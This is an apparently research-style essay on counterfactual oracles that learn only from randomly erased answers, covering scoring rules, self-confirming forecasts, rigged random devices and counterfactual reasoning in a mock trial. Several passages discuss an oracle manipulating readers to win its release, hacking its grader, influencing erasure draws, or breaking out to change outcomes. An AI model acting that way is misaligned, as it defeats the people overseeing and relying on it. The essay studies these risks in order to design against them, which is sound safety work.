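Fires and wars can dominate a forecast even though they are rare, because the average depends only on how likely each cause is relative to the others. If every chance in the invented example were a thousand times smaller, the forecast would still be 78. A common harmless cause reduces the effect of the disasters. In an office where everyone forgets to read one forecast in 100, the same disasters would lower the forecast only to 99.9. Disasters therefore have little effect on most forecasts in most offices, but they can dominate the forecast of an oracle that a whole country is waiting to hear from.

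Even when a harmless cause is common, a catastrophe can still spoil the prediction if the quantity has no upper limit. The investment index can't fall below zero, so a catastrophe with a 0.1% share of the unread cases can take at most 0.1 points off a forecast of 100. But suppose the ministry asks how many people will die in disasters next year, and the figure is 100 in an ordinary year and ten million in a catastrophe. The same 0.1% share then raises the expected number of deaths from 100 to about 10,100. This is a problem for warnings, the use of an unread forecast that *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* recommends. Asking for the median would keep the forecast at 100, but it would leave out unlikely disasters, which officials who want warnings also care about.

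Another fair objection is that a fire in one building hardly moves a national index. If the fire has no effect on investment, the index after a fire is 100 rather than 95, and the mixture rises from 78 to 80. The contamination is still 20 points, since sabotage and the catastrophe caused most of it. A local fire also can't explain an unread forecast if banks and newspapers receive their own copies. Removing the fire from the table leaves forgetting, sabotage and the catastrophe, each with a one-third share, and the forecast falls to 66.7.

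The most appealing reply is that an oracle that understands ordinary conversation could work out that the officials aren't asking about a war. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to have "semantic coverage", which means that it doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading of a question and treats any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. That would prevent a confident misreading, but the prediction might still mix the two readings. If the oracle assigns 90% probability to the reading with a harmless reason and 10% to the literal reading, averaging the two gives 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 78 = 97.8. That is not the right prediction under either reading, and the ministry might take it for a mild slowdown. It would be better for the oracle to report a prediction for each reading or ask which one the ministry meant.

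An oracle can also understand the question without having learned to answer it. Suppose it trained on forecasts that went unread for dull reasons, such as a full inbox. An oracle that infers the cause and one that supposes the forecast went unread for no reason would both have answered 100, so their training records would match. Their answers would differ only once the oracle had become so popular that dull reasons were no longer plausible. Rubi and Johannes describe this kind of underspecification, in which several policies fit the same training data, including some that predict the real world and some that predict a counterfactual one. And if the scoring covers every unread forecast, an oracle that correctly guesses what the ministry wants will lose points for answering accordingly.

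Clearer wording can remove some of the ambiguity. Fornasiere and colleagues begin their training questions with "I know you may give a different answer" so that the system doesn't treat the supposed answer as evidence about anything else. The ministry could similarly say that it expects people to read the forecast, then ask what would happen if, for no special reason, they didn't. That would settle which question the oracle has to answer, but answering it accurately is still an open problem.

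The ministry could also name a reason, but the reason has to account for every reader. If the ministry says that nobody read the forecast because the deputy forgot to forward it, the oracle still has to explain why the banks and newspapers didn't read their copies, and a cyberattack would explain that well.

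## Asking about a random erasure instead of an unread answer

A device that hides some forecasts at random helps far more if the ministry names it in the question. The ministry can ask what the index would be if a random draw had hidden the forecast from everyone, instead of what it would be if nobody read the forecast. The oracle then doesn't need to guess why nobody read it, and a random draw is unrelated to fires or wars.

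### From a noisy wire to an erased answer

The idea comes from research on AI systems that should change the world as little as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a signal that travels along a wire through unstable gas. They measure an AI's impact by comparing the world in which the signal gets through with the world in which the gas blocks it.

Armstrong, posting as Stuart_Armstrong, turned the wire example into a general method. The designer picks a random event that the AI can't manipulate, makes the outcome of interest depend on it, and defines the counterfactual by that event. The event could be a chaotic process or the recorded but unrevealed result of a past process. One application is erasing an oracle's output before anyone reads it. Another is a button that changes an AI's goals only if someone presses it and a random variable X is 1. The counterfactual in which the button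 has no effect is then X = 0, and X can still be 1 nearly every time.

The commenter So8res objected that an agent that evaluated its own choices this way would just be following causal decision theory. Armstrong replied that the recipe was for events that could have turned out differently, not for the agent's own decisions. An oracle's erasure is an event that could have turned out differently.

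### How the oracle earns its reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a complete oracle around the recipe. They make pessimistic assumptions: the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would get its readers to release it, which is what it wants most. Call the quantity in question F and the erasure event E. A round then goes like this:

1. The ministry asks for F, and the oracle submits a number o.
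2. A random draw decides whether E occurs.
3. If E does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads o. An automatic grader waits until June, takes the value of F from a source that the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.

Persuading readers therefore earns the oracle nothing. The reward is

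R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. If S is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², the expected reward works out as

−P(E) · [Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²].

An E in front of a square bracket still stands for an expected value. Var(F | E) is the variance of F in erased rounds. The oracle's answer can't change this variance or E[F | E], because nobody reads the answer in those rounds. It can change only the last term, which is smallest when o = E[F | E]. P(E) multiplies the whole expression, so making erasures rarer reduces how much the answer affects the total but doesn't change which answer is best.

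Christiano asked whether the oracle needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019) replied in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a system could do the job by only predicting the next item in a series of observations. The system receives a special message, e, whenever an erasure happens. To get the counterfactual forecast, it predicts the next observation as though e had just arrived. It can also predict without e, and the difference shows how much publication would change the outcome. If the ministry's oracle gave 110 without the message and 100 with it, publishing the forecast would account for ten points.

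### What the 26 companies showed

Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with fictional companies tested whether a network could learn this way. In erased rounds, the 26 companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on, down to 0. The oracle was a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only input was which company the question was about.

Once the network had learned these profits, every profitable company did 30% better in public rounds than the network predicted, because investors and customers reacted to the prediction. This gives an average squared error of about 19 across all 26 companies, which more training would not remove.

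If the network had also learned from public rounds, it would have kept adjusting its predictions to outcomes that those predictions had changed. For the company headed for a profit of 6, its prediction would have climbed from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and so on towards the self-confirming value. Because the network learned only from erasures, its prediction stayed at 6.

The experiment could not show whether an oracle confuses an erasure with an unread answer, because erasure was the only reason any prediction went unread. It also provides little evidence about manipulation, since such a small network cannot plan.

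### Erased and unread

Every erased answer goes unread, but an answer can go unread without an erasure. To see why conditioning on E avoids the contamination, we can add E to the causal graph from the beginning:

C → R, C → Y, R → Y, E → R.

No arrow leads into E, because nothing in the model influences the draw, and E affects the index Y only by stopping people from reading the forecast. Learning that E occurred therefore says nothing about the circumstances C:

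P(C = c | E) = P(C = c).

Since nobody reads an erased forecast, R is 0 whenever E occurs, and so

P(Y | E) = Σ_c P(Y | R = 0, C = c) · P(C = c).

This is the same sum as for the intervention do(R = 0). The device actually cuts reading off from its usual causes, whereas an intervention does so only in the model. Medical trials rely on the same principle. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, researchers can compare the two groups without worrying that sicker patients were more likely to get it.

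For a fire, Bayes' rule gives

P(fire | E) = P(E | fire) · P(fire) / P(E).

If the draw is independent of fires, P(E | fire) equals P(E), and the two cancel whether the device hides one forecast in ten or one in ten billion. With the ministry's invented figures, the forecast given E is 99.999 even if the device hides only one forecast in a million. Conditioning on an unread answer at the same rate gave 78.4.

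Disasters stay in the forecast at their ordinary chances, which is what a ministry that wants warnings needs. Suppose a catastrophe has a one in 100,000 chance of happening and would kill ten million people. Given E, it adds 100 to the expected number of deaths, as it should. If the forecast were instead conditional on an unread answer, and the catastrophe caused a fifth of the unread cases, it would add two million.

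The ministry's question should specify that a random draw deleted the forecast. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, suggests asking how likely an event is if the AI's output has no influence on reality, for instance because it is immediately deleted. That wording leaves open what caused the deletion. If officials delete the forecasts that alarm them, a deletion is evidence of trouble in the economy.

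The same paper warns about scenarios that contradict the AI's training data. The probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is undefined if P(A) is zero, so any answer might then look valid. A working device avoids this problem by making erasures actually happen now and then.

### What the set-up must guarantee

The draw must be the only reason the device hides a forecast. Engineers might think it safest for the device to hide the forecast when the power goes out. Suppose it hides one forecast in 1,000 by design, and also hides the forecast in any catastrophe that cuts the power, which happens one time in 100,000. One hidden forecast in 101 then coincides with a catastrophe, which lowers the prediction to about 99.2. The ministry can avoid this by defining E as the number drawn, which it keeps in a log, rather than as the state of the device. A sealed list of random digits is a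 better source for the number than the weather, which is chaotic but also affects harvests and building work.

The oracle must also be unable to predict or influence the draw. If it could predict the draw, it might take care only over the answers that the grader would see and write anything in the rest, which are the ones people read. If it could influence the draw, the scoring rule could give it a reason to do so. When the score is the negative squared error, a graded answer nearly always scores below zero, while an ungraded one scores zero, so the oracle would do best by preventing erasures. Adding a large bonus to every graded answer would instead give it a reason to cause erasures.

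The grader needs a result to grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. Missing results can also bias the oracle. If the grader skips rounds in which a catastrophe closes the statistics office, the oracle learns to predict the index for worlds in which the office stays open. This barely affects a forecast of business investment, but an oracle trained this way to give warnings would leave out the worst disasters.

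Someone might also take over the source of the results. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, imagines an oracle that expects a hostile government or another AI to gain control of its training data, and so might give answers that serve the intruder. The grader teaches the oracle to predict whatever number someone records in June, so the ministry has to make sure that this is the true index.

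### What the oracle learns from erased rounds

Even with a perfect device, an oracle might learn to predict the world in which its answer goes unread for any reason. Whether training corrects this depends on which rounds the grader scores. If it scores every unread round, the oracle learns to say 78. If it scores only the rounds the draw selected, almost all the scored rounds are ordinary days, when the index is near 100. An oracle that said 78 would then be about 22 points too low nearly every time, so training would push its answer up.

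Dai explains that in ordinary machine learning terms, "erasure" just means that the draw has selected a round for training. Christiano, in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the selection should come after the system has answered. Developers usually collect training data first and deploy the system later. By then the world may have changed, or the system may have picked up patterns that held only in the training data. If the selection comes after the answer and the system can't predict it, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the cases people use it for. A system that does well on the training cases must then do well on the others too. Christiano thinks this is more than most present systems need, but finds it reassuring that such a robust method exists for extreme ones.

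For the ministry's oracle, doing well means predicting the erased world accurately. Christiano's guarantee covers the oracle's answers, not its private reasoning. If the oracle reasons in terms of unread answers, it will be corrected only as far as its answers are wrong in graded rounds, and sometimes the errors are tiny. Suppose the device hides one forecast in 100. Reasoning from "nobody read it" then gives a forecast of about 99.9, and reasoning from E gives 99.999. If the index typically differs from its expected value by five points, it would take about 10,000 graded answers to distinguish the two forecasts.

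The confusion does no harm as long as erasures are that common. But if the ministry, satisfied with the oracle's record, cuts the rate to one in a million, the oracle's answer could drift down to 78.4, and there would almost never be a graded round to reveal the mistake. Armstrong's message e offers some protection, because the oracle sees it only in rounds that the draw selected and can learn its meaning from those alone.

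Training on past events seems easier than erasing answers, and the oracle's answers cannot have affected those events either. But Rubi and Johannes explain why the two methods may produce different oracles. In an erased round, the forecast would normally have influenced the world, and only an unlikely event prevented it. For the ministry, this means a quarter in which firms were waiting for a forecast that never came. Data from before the oracle existed contain no such quarters, so the oracle would have to extrapolate to them.

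Christiano's guarantee covers only performance over the whole run of questions, so an oracle could do well on average and still fail on a rare kind of question that the draw has seldom selected. Dai adds that a system that keeps learning can eventually adapt when conditions change, but may perform very badly in the meantime.

### Objections to the design

Even if a manipulative answer earns no reward, the oracle could still give one by chance. Early in training, it tries answers more or less at random, and most of them go to readers. One could happen to be a message that persuades people to release the oracle. The chance is minute, though, and nothing in the training pushes the oracle towards such a message. The ministry could reduce the risk further by training the oracle on past data before anyone reads its answers, and by accepting only a number between 0 and 200. Armstrong and O'Rourke's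 other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, relies on a similar restriction, allowing only answers from a list that people consider safe.

Alex Turner, commenting on Dai's post, raised a harder problem. The grader is a physical machine, and a capable oracle might find a way to interfere with it. Even if the grader were hard to hack, Turner argued, people would still be running a system that was looking for ways to hurt them. Dai replied that the grader can be extremely simple, since it keeps the answer in memory, waits for the official figure and measures the distance between them. Christiano added that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error, does not optimise for hacking.

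But training might not rule out hacking. One oracle might try to minimise the real distance between its answer and the index, while another tries to minimise whatever number the grader reports. They behave identically until they get a chance to hack the grader, so nobody can tell them apart from their training records. Dai then noticed that even the first oracle could be dangerous, because it could reduce the real distance by breaking out and changing the index. The ministry needs an oracle that tries to be accurate while ignoring any influence it has on the index, and Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

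The design also assumes that the oracle optimises only for the current round. An oracle that optimised for later rounds too could use today's published forecast to make next year's economy easier to predict, even though it gets no reward for today's forecast. In the same discussion, a commenter called Ofer described a training method that would produce such an oracle. The method scrambles the whole network after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success, so a network that lasts a long time is one whose behaviour secures its own future successes.

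Each step of gradient descent, by contrast, reduces only the error on the current answer. Dai argued that it would therefore steer away from any concern for later rounds if that concern made the current answer worse. Evan Hubinger was less confident, because he thought agents that care about the future might be simpler or easier for training to find, and so could emerge even if nothing rewarded them for caring. The 26-company network was too simple to settle this.

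Erasing one oracle's answer is also not enough if there are others. Suppose the central bank has its own oracle, with its own random draws, and firms trust it as much as the ministry's. If the ministry's draw hides a forecast, firms still read the bank's. If the bank has published 110, the index comes in at 110, so 110 is the correct forecast for the ministry's oracle even when its own forecast is erased. The bank's oracle can reach 110 by the same reasoning. Rubi and Johannes describe this with two AI companies whose oracles forecast semiconductor prices, and conclude that the pair can settle only on self-confirming forecasts. A shared draw that hid both forecasts would solve the problem for the ministry and the bank, but every other influential forecaster would have to use the same draw.

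### Newer ways to keep influence out of training

Influence can also enter through the way people choose among trained systems. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several ways a predictor might come to exploit its effect on outcomes even if nobody deliberately trained it to. For example, developers may train many models and keep the best, or companies may compete for customers. If the ministry trained ten oracles on erased rounds and then kept the one with the best public record, it would favour oracles whose forecasts came true because people believed them. The ministry should compare them on erased rounds only. The paper proposes a different remedy, having predictors compete in a zero-sum game.

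Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that doesn't need erasures. Developers must train it and choose between versions using only a fixed set of data. They can't use what happens after a version publishes an answer to reward, correct or select that version. They may add later outcomes to a larger dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. The ministry could therefore read every forecast.

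Using a fixed dataset would lose two things that random erasures provide. First, the dataset contains no cases from the period in which people use the predictor, so Christiano's guarantee does not apply. Second, the outcomes that enter the next dataset come from a world where people had read the forecasts, so the predictor has to infer how much of the June figure was due to publication. Erased rounds would show this directly.

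Bengio and colleagues do have an answer to the worry about what training really produces. They consider harms that would require a predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or to get some answers very badly wrong. They then prove, under stated conditions, that the chance of ending up with such a predictor is at most

C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. The bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small enough. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because coordinated errors are rare among all possible errors and training contains no signal that favours harmful consequences, but the theorem does not establish either point. The same argument could support an oracle that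 learns from erased rounds, since its published answers do not affect its training either, provided the draws and the grader are sound.

Erasures could also help with a problem that Heitzig leaves open. His oracle needs information about how people would react to every report it might give, but each round shows only their reaction to the report it did give. Randomly erased rounds would show what happens when people get no report, which is where his calculation starts.

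## How rare the erasure can be

The ministry loses a forecast with every erasure, so the officials would like erasures to be as rare as possible. The reward rule allows this, since making erasures rarer doesn't change the oracle's best answer.

An erasure can also cost much more than an answer. In *Contest*, a 2019 blog post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong imagines choosing among a million AI safety projects. After an erasure, the funder picks two teams at random, pays both for a year and compares their work to give the grader a result. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in the model it plans with. Nobody loses a real answer, but there are no real erased rounds in which to catch the oracle's mistakes.

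If an oracle learns from erasures and one answer in a million is erased, a ministry that asks four questions a year would wait about 250,000 years for the first graded answer. An oracle that answered a million questions a day would get one graded answer daily, but the erasure rate might still be too low. In a comment on Stuart_Armstrong's recipe, Christiano argues that an oracle that conditions on an extremely improbable event may start to believe strange things about the world, and that people may behave strangely when a device that almost never fails does fail. Christiano therefore prefers to condition on events that are reasonably likely.

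### Doubts about the device

The strange beliefs Christiano has in mind are sceptical hypotheses, on which the world is not what it seems. For the ministry's oracle, one such hypothesis is that the random device isn't random. The forecast of 99.999 given an erasure took an honest draw for granted. Suppose instead that the oracle gives a small probability h to a rival hypothesis, on which someone has rigged the device to hide this quarter's forecast. Let ε be the chance of an erasure if the device is honest. If it is rigged, the erasure is certain, so Bayes' rule gives

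P(rigged | E) = h / (h + (1 − h) · ε) ≈ h / (h + ε).

When h equals ε, the oracle thinks a rigged device is as likely as an honest one. This distorts the forecast only if the index would be different in the rigged case. Suppose the rigging would be part of a wider attack that brings the index down to 60, and that h is one in a million. Leaving other disasters aside, the forecast is then 100 − 40 · P(rigged | E):

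| Chance of an erasure | Probability that the device is rigged, given an erasure | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 99.996 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 99.6 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 60 |

To keep the error under 0.1 points, ε must be more than 399 times h, which comes to about one in 2,500. Christiano says only that there is a lower bound. Its size depends on h, which nobody can measure directly.

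Ordinary human error can make h as large as one in a million. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is flawed, the overall chance is just over one in a million. If the catastrophe happens, the report's argument was probably flawed.

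The same goes for engineers who promise that their device hides one forecast in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the design is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the flaw hides this forecast, the combined chance is one in a million, which is the h used in the table. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate for a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in 1–2% of cases.

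Random number generators do fail in this way. In October 2025 AMD published a bulletin about a fault in its Zen 5 processors. Their built-in random number instruction could return 0 too often while signalling success. Anvin (2025), in *[PATCH] x86/amd*, quotes the engineer Gregory Price, who found conditions in which 0 made up more than 10% of the apparently successful draws.

Suppose the ministry's device draws a 32-bit number on such a chip and hides the forecast if the number is 0. A fair draw gives 0 about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the fault has a one-in-a-million chance of being active today, a 0 is about 430 times as likely to come from the fault as from a fair draw. With a 16-bit number, a fair draw gives 0 once in 65,536 tries, and a 0 is about 150 times as likely to come from a fair draw as from the fault.

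A faulty chip does no harm if the fault is unrelated to investment. But Price reproduced the fault by running many tasks on the chip at once, and the ministry's computers might be busiest during a financial panic. One workaround AMD suggested, treating 0 as a failure and drawing again, would stop this device from ever hiding a forecast.

### Can the oracle's doubts be removed?

Experience rules out some sceptical hypotheses. The ministry has published forecasts, so the device can't be hiding all of them. In any remaining hypothesis, the device has worked so far but does something different this time. This is less contrived than it sounds, because the oracle learns only from erased rounds, which could give an intruder a good reason to wait for the right moment and then force an erasure.

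In a stranger case that Dai mentions, the oracle comes to believe that it probably lives in a simulation whose operators will one day change its training signal. Years of ordinary results would not refute this belief. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises a related problem for models that predict what would follow from a supposed event. If the event is that a complete solution to AI alignment appears right now, the most likely explanation may be that a malign superintelligent AI already exists. Such explanations can become more plausible as the supposed event becomes less probable.

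The designers could try to make the oracle certain that the draw is random. Christiano warns that giving an AI a very confident model of the world soon leads to odd results of its own. For example, if h were exactly zero and a broken chip produced ten zeros in a row, the oracle would have to attribute them to luck or find some even odder explanation.

The ministry could instead ask what would happen if a fair draw hid the forecast. That would be the right question, but the grader can't distinguish a fair draw from a rigged one and scores the forecast in both cases. An oracle optimizing for a high score will therefore still account for the possibility of rigging.

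It would help more to use two independent devices and hide the forecast only if both call for it. Suppose each device calls for an erasure once in 1,000 rounds and has one chance in a million of being rigged. Two honest devices both call for an erasure once in a million rounds. One rigged device and one honest one both call for it about twice in a billion rounds, so the probability of rigging given an erasure falls from 50% to 0.2%. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that a second, independent argument leaves less room for error. But two devices would not protect against an intruder who controls the whole building or against the operators of a simulation.

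### People who don't believe in bad luck

Christiano considers human behaviour the more serious problem. His example is a button that sets off explosives with a probability of 99.9999%, and an AI that makes its decisions as if they will never go off. This is meant to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. But if the explosives did fail, people would probably panic and turn the machine off anyway, so the AI still has a reason to keep them away from the button.

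Something similar could happen at the ministry. On 1 March no forecast appears, and the log shows a one-in-a-million draw. Few officials would accept that as an explanation. They might suspect sabotage, close the website and call in the security services. Once the news got out, firms might put off their orders. If this lowered the index to 90, then 90 would be the correct forecast given an erasure, and the ministry would publish it in every quarter without one.

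This can happen even if the oracle has no doubts about the device. The erasure lowers the forecast here by causing trouble, rather than by being evidence of trouble, as it is under the sceptical hypotheses. In the causal graph, E now affects the index Y through people's alarm as well as through reading. Intervening on E would not help, because setting the draw by hand would alarm people just as much.

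To address panic and the temptation to switch the AI on again, Armstrong proposed putting two blocks in the path of the signal that turns the AI on. A common block stops the signal with probability 1%, and a rare block stops whatever gets through with probability ε. People can see that something stopped the signal, but not which block did. The AI defines its counterfactual by the rare block alone.

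The signal reaches the rare block 99% of the time, so that block stops it with a probability of 0.99ε. If people know only that something stopped the signal, the probability that it was the common block is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99ε) = 1 / (1 + 99ε) ≈ 1 − 100ε.

If ε is one in a million, people should be 99.99% sure that the common block is the cause. That block happens one time in a hundred, so they have no reason to panic, and it is common enough to plan for. They might, for example, take out insurance or promise in advance not to try again immediately.

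People can know about both blocks, and even that the AI's objective counts only the rare one, without changing the calculation, as long as they can't tell which block acted. Keeping that secret is harder. At the ministry, the automatic grader starts work after a rare block, so it would have to appear to do the same after a common one. The engineers who can read the log would have to avoid looking at it until June. Anyone who found out that the rare block had acted would be back in the situation Christiano describes.

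The remedy also gives up most of what the ministry wanted. The common block hides one forecast in 100, so the officials lose as many answers as they would with a single device that erased 1% of forecasts and graded every erased one. Using two blocks is worthwhile only if grading is the expensive part, as it is for the funder who has to pay two teams for a year.

The arrangement doesn't reduce the oracle's own suspicions. People compare their suspicions with a chance of 1%, but the oracle conditions on the rare block, so it has to compare h with ε. If h and ε are both one in a million, the officials blame the common block while the oracle gives even odds that someone has rigged the device.

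### Asking again

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid officials from asking for another forecast when one is erased. Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of a second oracle's answer to the same question. The ministry wants to know E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected index if people read neither answer. But the first oracle is rewarded whenever E₁ occurs, so it reports E[F | E₁]. If it predicts that officials will turn to the second oracle, its forecast describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

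In the ministry's case, the second oracle answers 100, and publishing that answer raises the index to 103, so the first oracle answers about 103. If the index rises by 0.7 points for each extra point in the forecast between 100 and 110, the first oracle answers about 105 with two oracles in reserve and about 106.6 with three.

If the officials keep asking until an answer gets through, the method fails completely. Write g(p) for the index when the ministry publishes p, and suppose the oracle gives the same answer x every time. After an erasure, the officials ask again and eventually publish x, so the index is g(x) in erased rounds as well. The most accurate answer then satisfies

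x = g(x),

which makes x a self-confirming forecast. The oracle can choose between 90 and 110 again, and the erasures have achieved nothing.

A reader of *Oracle paper*, the blog post that announced the design, suggested having the oracle assume that nobody will read any of its future answers either, so that people could repeat a question as often as they liked. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be predicting a world in which n answers in a row had been erased, which has a probability of εⁿ and would probably leave the person asking very frustrated. If ε is one in 100, three erasures in a row have a probability of one in a million, which was low enough for the oracle to give even odds that the device was rigged. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller and forbid repeats. A smaller ε means fewer lost answers and less temptation to ask again, but Christiano's lower bound limits how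 small it can be.

Another suggestion, from the discussion of *Contest*, is to raise the chance of an erasure with each further question. The entrant who proposed it wanted to let people ask the oracle smaller questions while they worked out the answer to an erased one. If the chances were 1 in 100, then 1 in 10, then 1 in 2, all three answers would be erased once in 2,000 times, far more often than once in a million. But people who asked a third question would lose the answer half the time.

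The ministry could also let the draw of 1 March apply until June, so that every repeat of the question gets the same treatment. But repeats can be hard to recognise. Rubi and Johannes expect users to rephrase a question or break it into parts. Answers to related questions can also reveal the hidden answer. For example, an official who can't get the investment index might ask how many machine tools firms will buy.

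A stricter rule from the *Contest* discussion is to stop using all oracles for N days after erasing a forecast that looks N days ahead. "Erasure insurance" would compensate users. This would disrupt the ministry little, because it asks only one question a quarter. But an oracle that answers 100 questions a day, each about events 120 days ahead, would work for only about a day between 120-day shutdowns if one answer in 100 were erased. For it to stay open 99% of the time, the erasure rate would have to be only about one in 1.2 million.

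A busy oracle can avoid such a tiny rate by using one draw for many questions, which Armstrong and O'Rourke allow. If it collected 120 days' worth of questions and made one draw for them all, it could keep the rate at one in 100 and still be closed only 1% of the time. It would have to answer the whole batch before anyone read any of the answers. Otherwise, the first published answer would reveal that there had been no erasure, and the oracle would have no reason to take care over the rest. Users might therefore wait four months for an answer.

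### Other people's oracles

None of these rules binds anyone outside the ministry, such as a central bank with its own oracle and random draws. If firms trust ten such oracles equally and one forecast is hidden, they still have the other nine. Rubi and Johannes conclude that in such a group, an oracle that predicts a world without its own answer is no different from an ordinary one. The rules of *Contest* therefore bar a second oracle from working on the same problem unless the entrant can show that this would be safe.

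Oracles used at different times can also affect one another. One entrant in the contest proposed that, after an erasure, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. If it predicts well, people learn today what they would have known in a week. But if they consult another oracle during that week, its answer may shape the message, and that answer may depend on what people would write another week later. The entrant feared that a hostile AI built years from now could use such a chain to send instructions back to the present.

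Another commenter replied that the hostile AI would have to be willing to accept a loss in its own world, where the erasure happened, to gain power in another where it didn't. The N-day pause would break the chain, because nobody could consult a second oracle until the period covered by the first one's forecast had ended. But every oracle owner would have to observe the pause, including firms that could profit by asking while their competitors waited.

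## Surgery, nearest worlds and substitute oracles

A random device deprives the ministry of some of its answers, and other people's oracles can undo its effect. The ministry could avoid losing answers by leaving out the device and telling the oracle how to suppose that nobody reads the forecast. Armstrong compares four ways of supposing something in *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a 2021 blog post about a murder trial with characters from *Romeo and Juliet*.

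### A juror who must ignore a brawl

RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. A journalist testifying lets slip that RM once fought the Capulet gang in a street brawl. The judge interrupts to say that RM's conviction for the brawl is spent, so the jury must "act as if RM was not involved in the street brawl". To obey, a juror has to imagine a world in which RM stayed out of the brawl, and several different worlds fit that description.

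The juror starts with a causal graph. If RM took part in the brawl, he is almost certainly of bad character, and if he is of bad character, the other evidence makes him almost certainly guilty. His part in the brawl would also explain what the journalist and the judge said. Armstrong gives their remarks a probability of 99.9% if RM was in the brawl and 0.1% if he was not.

An intervention sets the brawl to "no" and cuts it off from its causes, so the juror doesn't have to explain why RM stayed away. But the juror still remembers a journalist and a judge talking as if RM had been there, and an order to ignore a brawl is itself good evidence that there was one. Something else must now explain what they both said. Suppose, with invented figures, that the 0.1% consists of a 0.01% chance of an honest mix-up and a 0.09% chance that conspirators pressured both of them. With the brawl ruled out,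 the probability of a conspiracy is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. Armstrong calls this the "vast conspiracy" problem. Conspirators wouldn't need to frame a guilty man, so the juror will lean towards acquittal, although the judge only wanted the jury to disregard the brawl.

Evidential conditioning has the same trouble with the remarks, and it also requires a reason why RM was not in the brawl. Armstrong adds a tattoo that marks RM as a member of the Montague gang. The jurors have seen it, and they know that the whole gang took part. Conditioning cuts no arrows, so if RM was not in the brawl, he is not in the gang, and the tattoo must have another explanation. Armstrong suggests a mad tattooist who tattoos people in their sleep. With someone like that at large, a juror might also doubt the rest of the case against RM.

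An intervention avoids the tattooist by cutting the arrow from gang membership to the brawl. The juror then believes that RM is in the gang, that the whole gang fought, and that RM didn't. Armstrong finds these beliefs inelegant but not fatal. However, they depend on which way the arrow runs. If the brawl was an initiation ceremony, taking part made RM a member. Setting the brawl to "no" then takes him out of the gang, and the counterfactual involves the tattooist again.

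### Should later evidence stay fixed?

The conspiracy arises only because the juror keeps the remarks fixed. Pearl's standard recipe for a counterfactual, as described in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), keeps the inferred background, replaces the action and runs the equations forward again. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) states that a variable keeps its actual value if no causal path leads to it from the intervention. The remarks are downstream of the brawl, so the recipe recalculates them instead of keeping them. Without a brawl there would almost certainly have been no remarks, and the juror would not need a conspiracy.

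The recipe can still defeat the judge's purpose, because it keeps whatever the juror has learned about the causes of the brawl. Armstrong's arrow runs from the brawl to bad character, but it is at least as natural to think that violent men get into brawls. Suppose that one accused man in ten is violent, that violent men join a brawl like this half the time, and that other men do so 1% of the time. After hearing about the brawl, the juror should think RM violent with a probability of

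0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

An intervention on the brawl does not change its causes, so the figure stays at 85% and the spent conviction counts against RM as much as before. A juror who never heard the remarks and just assumed that RM was not in the brawl would say 5%. The judge presumably wants something like this juror's answer.

Later evidence matters to the ministry mainly when officials ask about the past. On 1 March, nothing has happened yet that the oracle would have to explain. But in June, the officials may want to know what difference their forecast made. Suppose they published 110, which would normally bring the index to 110, but the index came in at 112. An oracle following Pearl's recipe infers that something else added two points, removes the readers, and runs the model forward to get 102. An oracle that kept the March newspapers fixed, all of them quoting 110,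 would have to suppose a leak or a hoax to explain the articles. Firms would still have believed the articles and ordered their machines, so this oracle would answer 112 and conclude that the forecast had made no difference.

### Worlds the juror knows to be false

Armstrong's other two readings let the juror give up some observations. In the "closest world" reading, the juror changes as little as possible to get a world that makes sense without the brawl. The juror only has to suppose that the journalist and the judge never made their remarks and that RM has no tattoo. The conspiracy and the tattooist stay as unlikely as they were before the trial. The juror knows that this world is not the real one, but it is ordinary and easy to imagine. Finding the closest world requires a measure of the distance between worlds, though, which Armstrong leaves for later.

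The "closest model" reading is for jurors who know too much. A juror might be an old friend of RM who heard him plan the brawl for days, watched it happen and has the videos. To remove all this, the friend would have to give up much of their own past. Armstrong proposes that the friend instead imagine how a juror who had never met RM would take the judge's order, and reason as that juror would.

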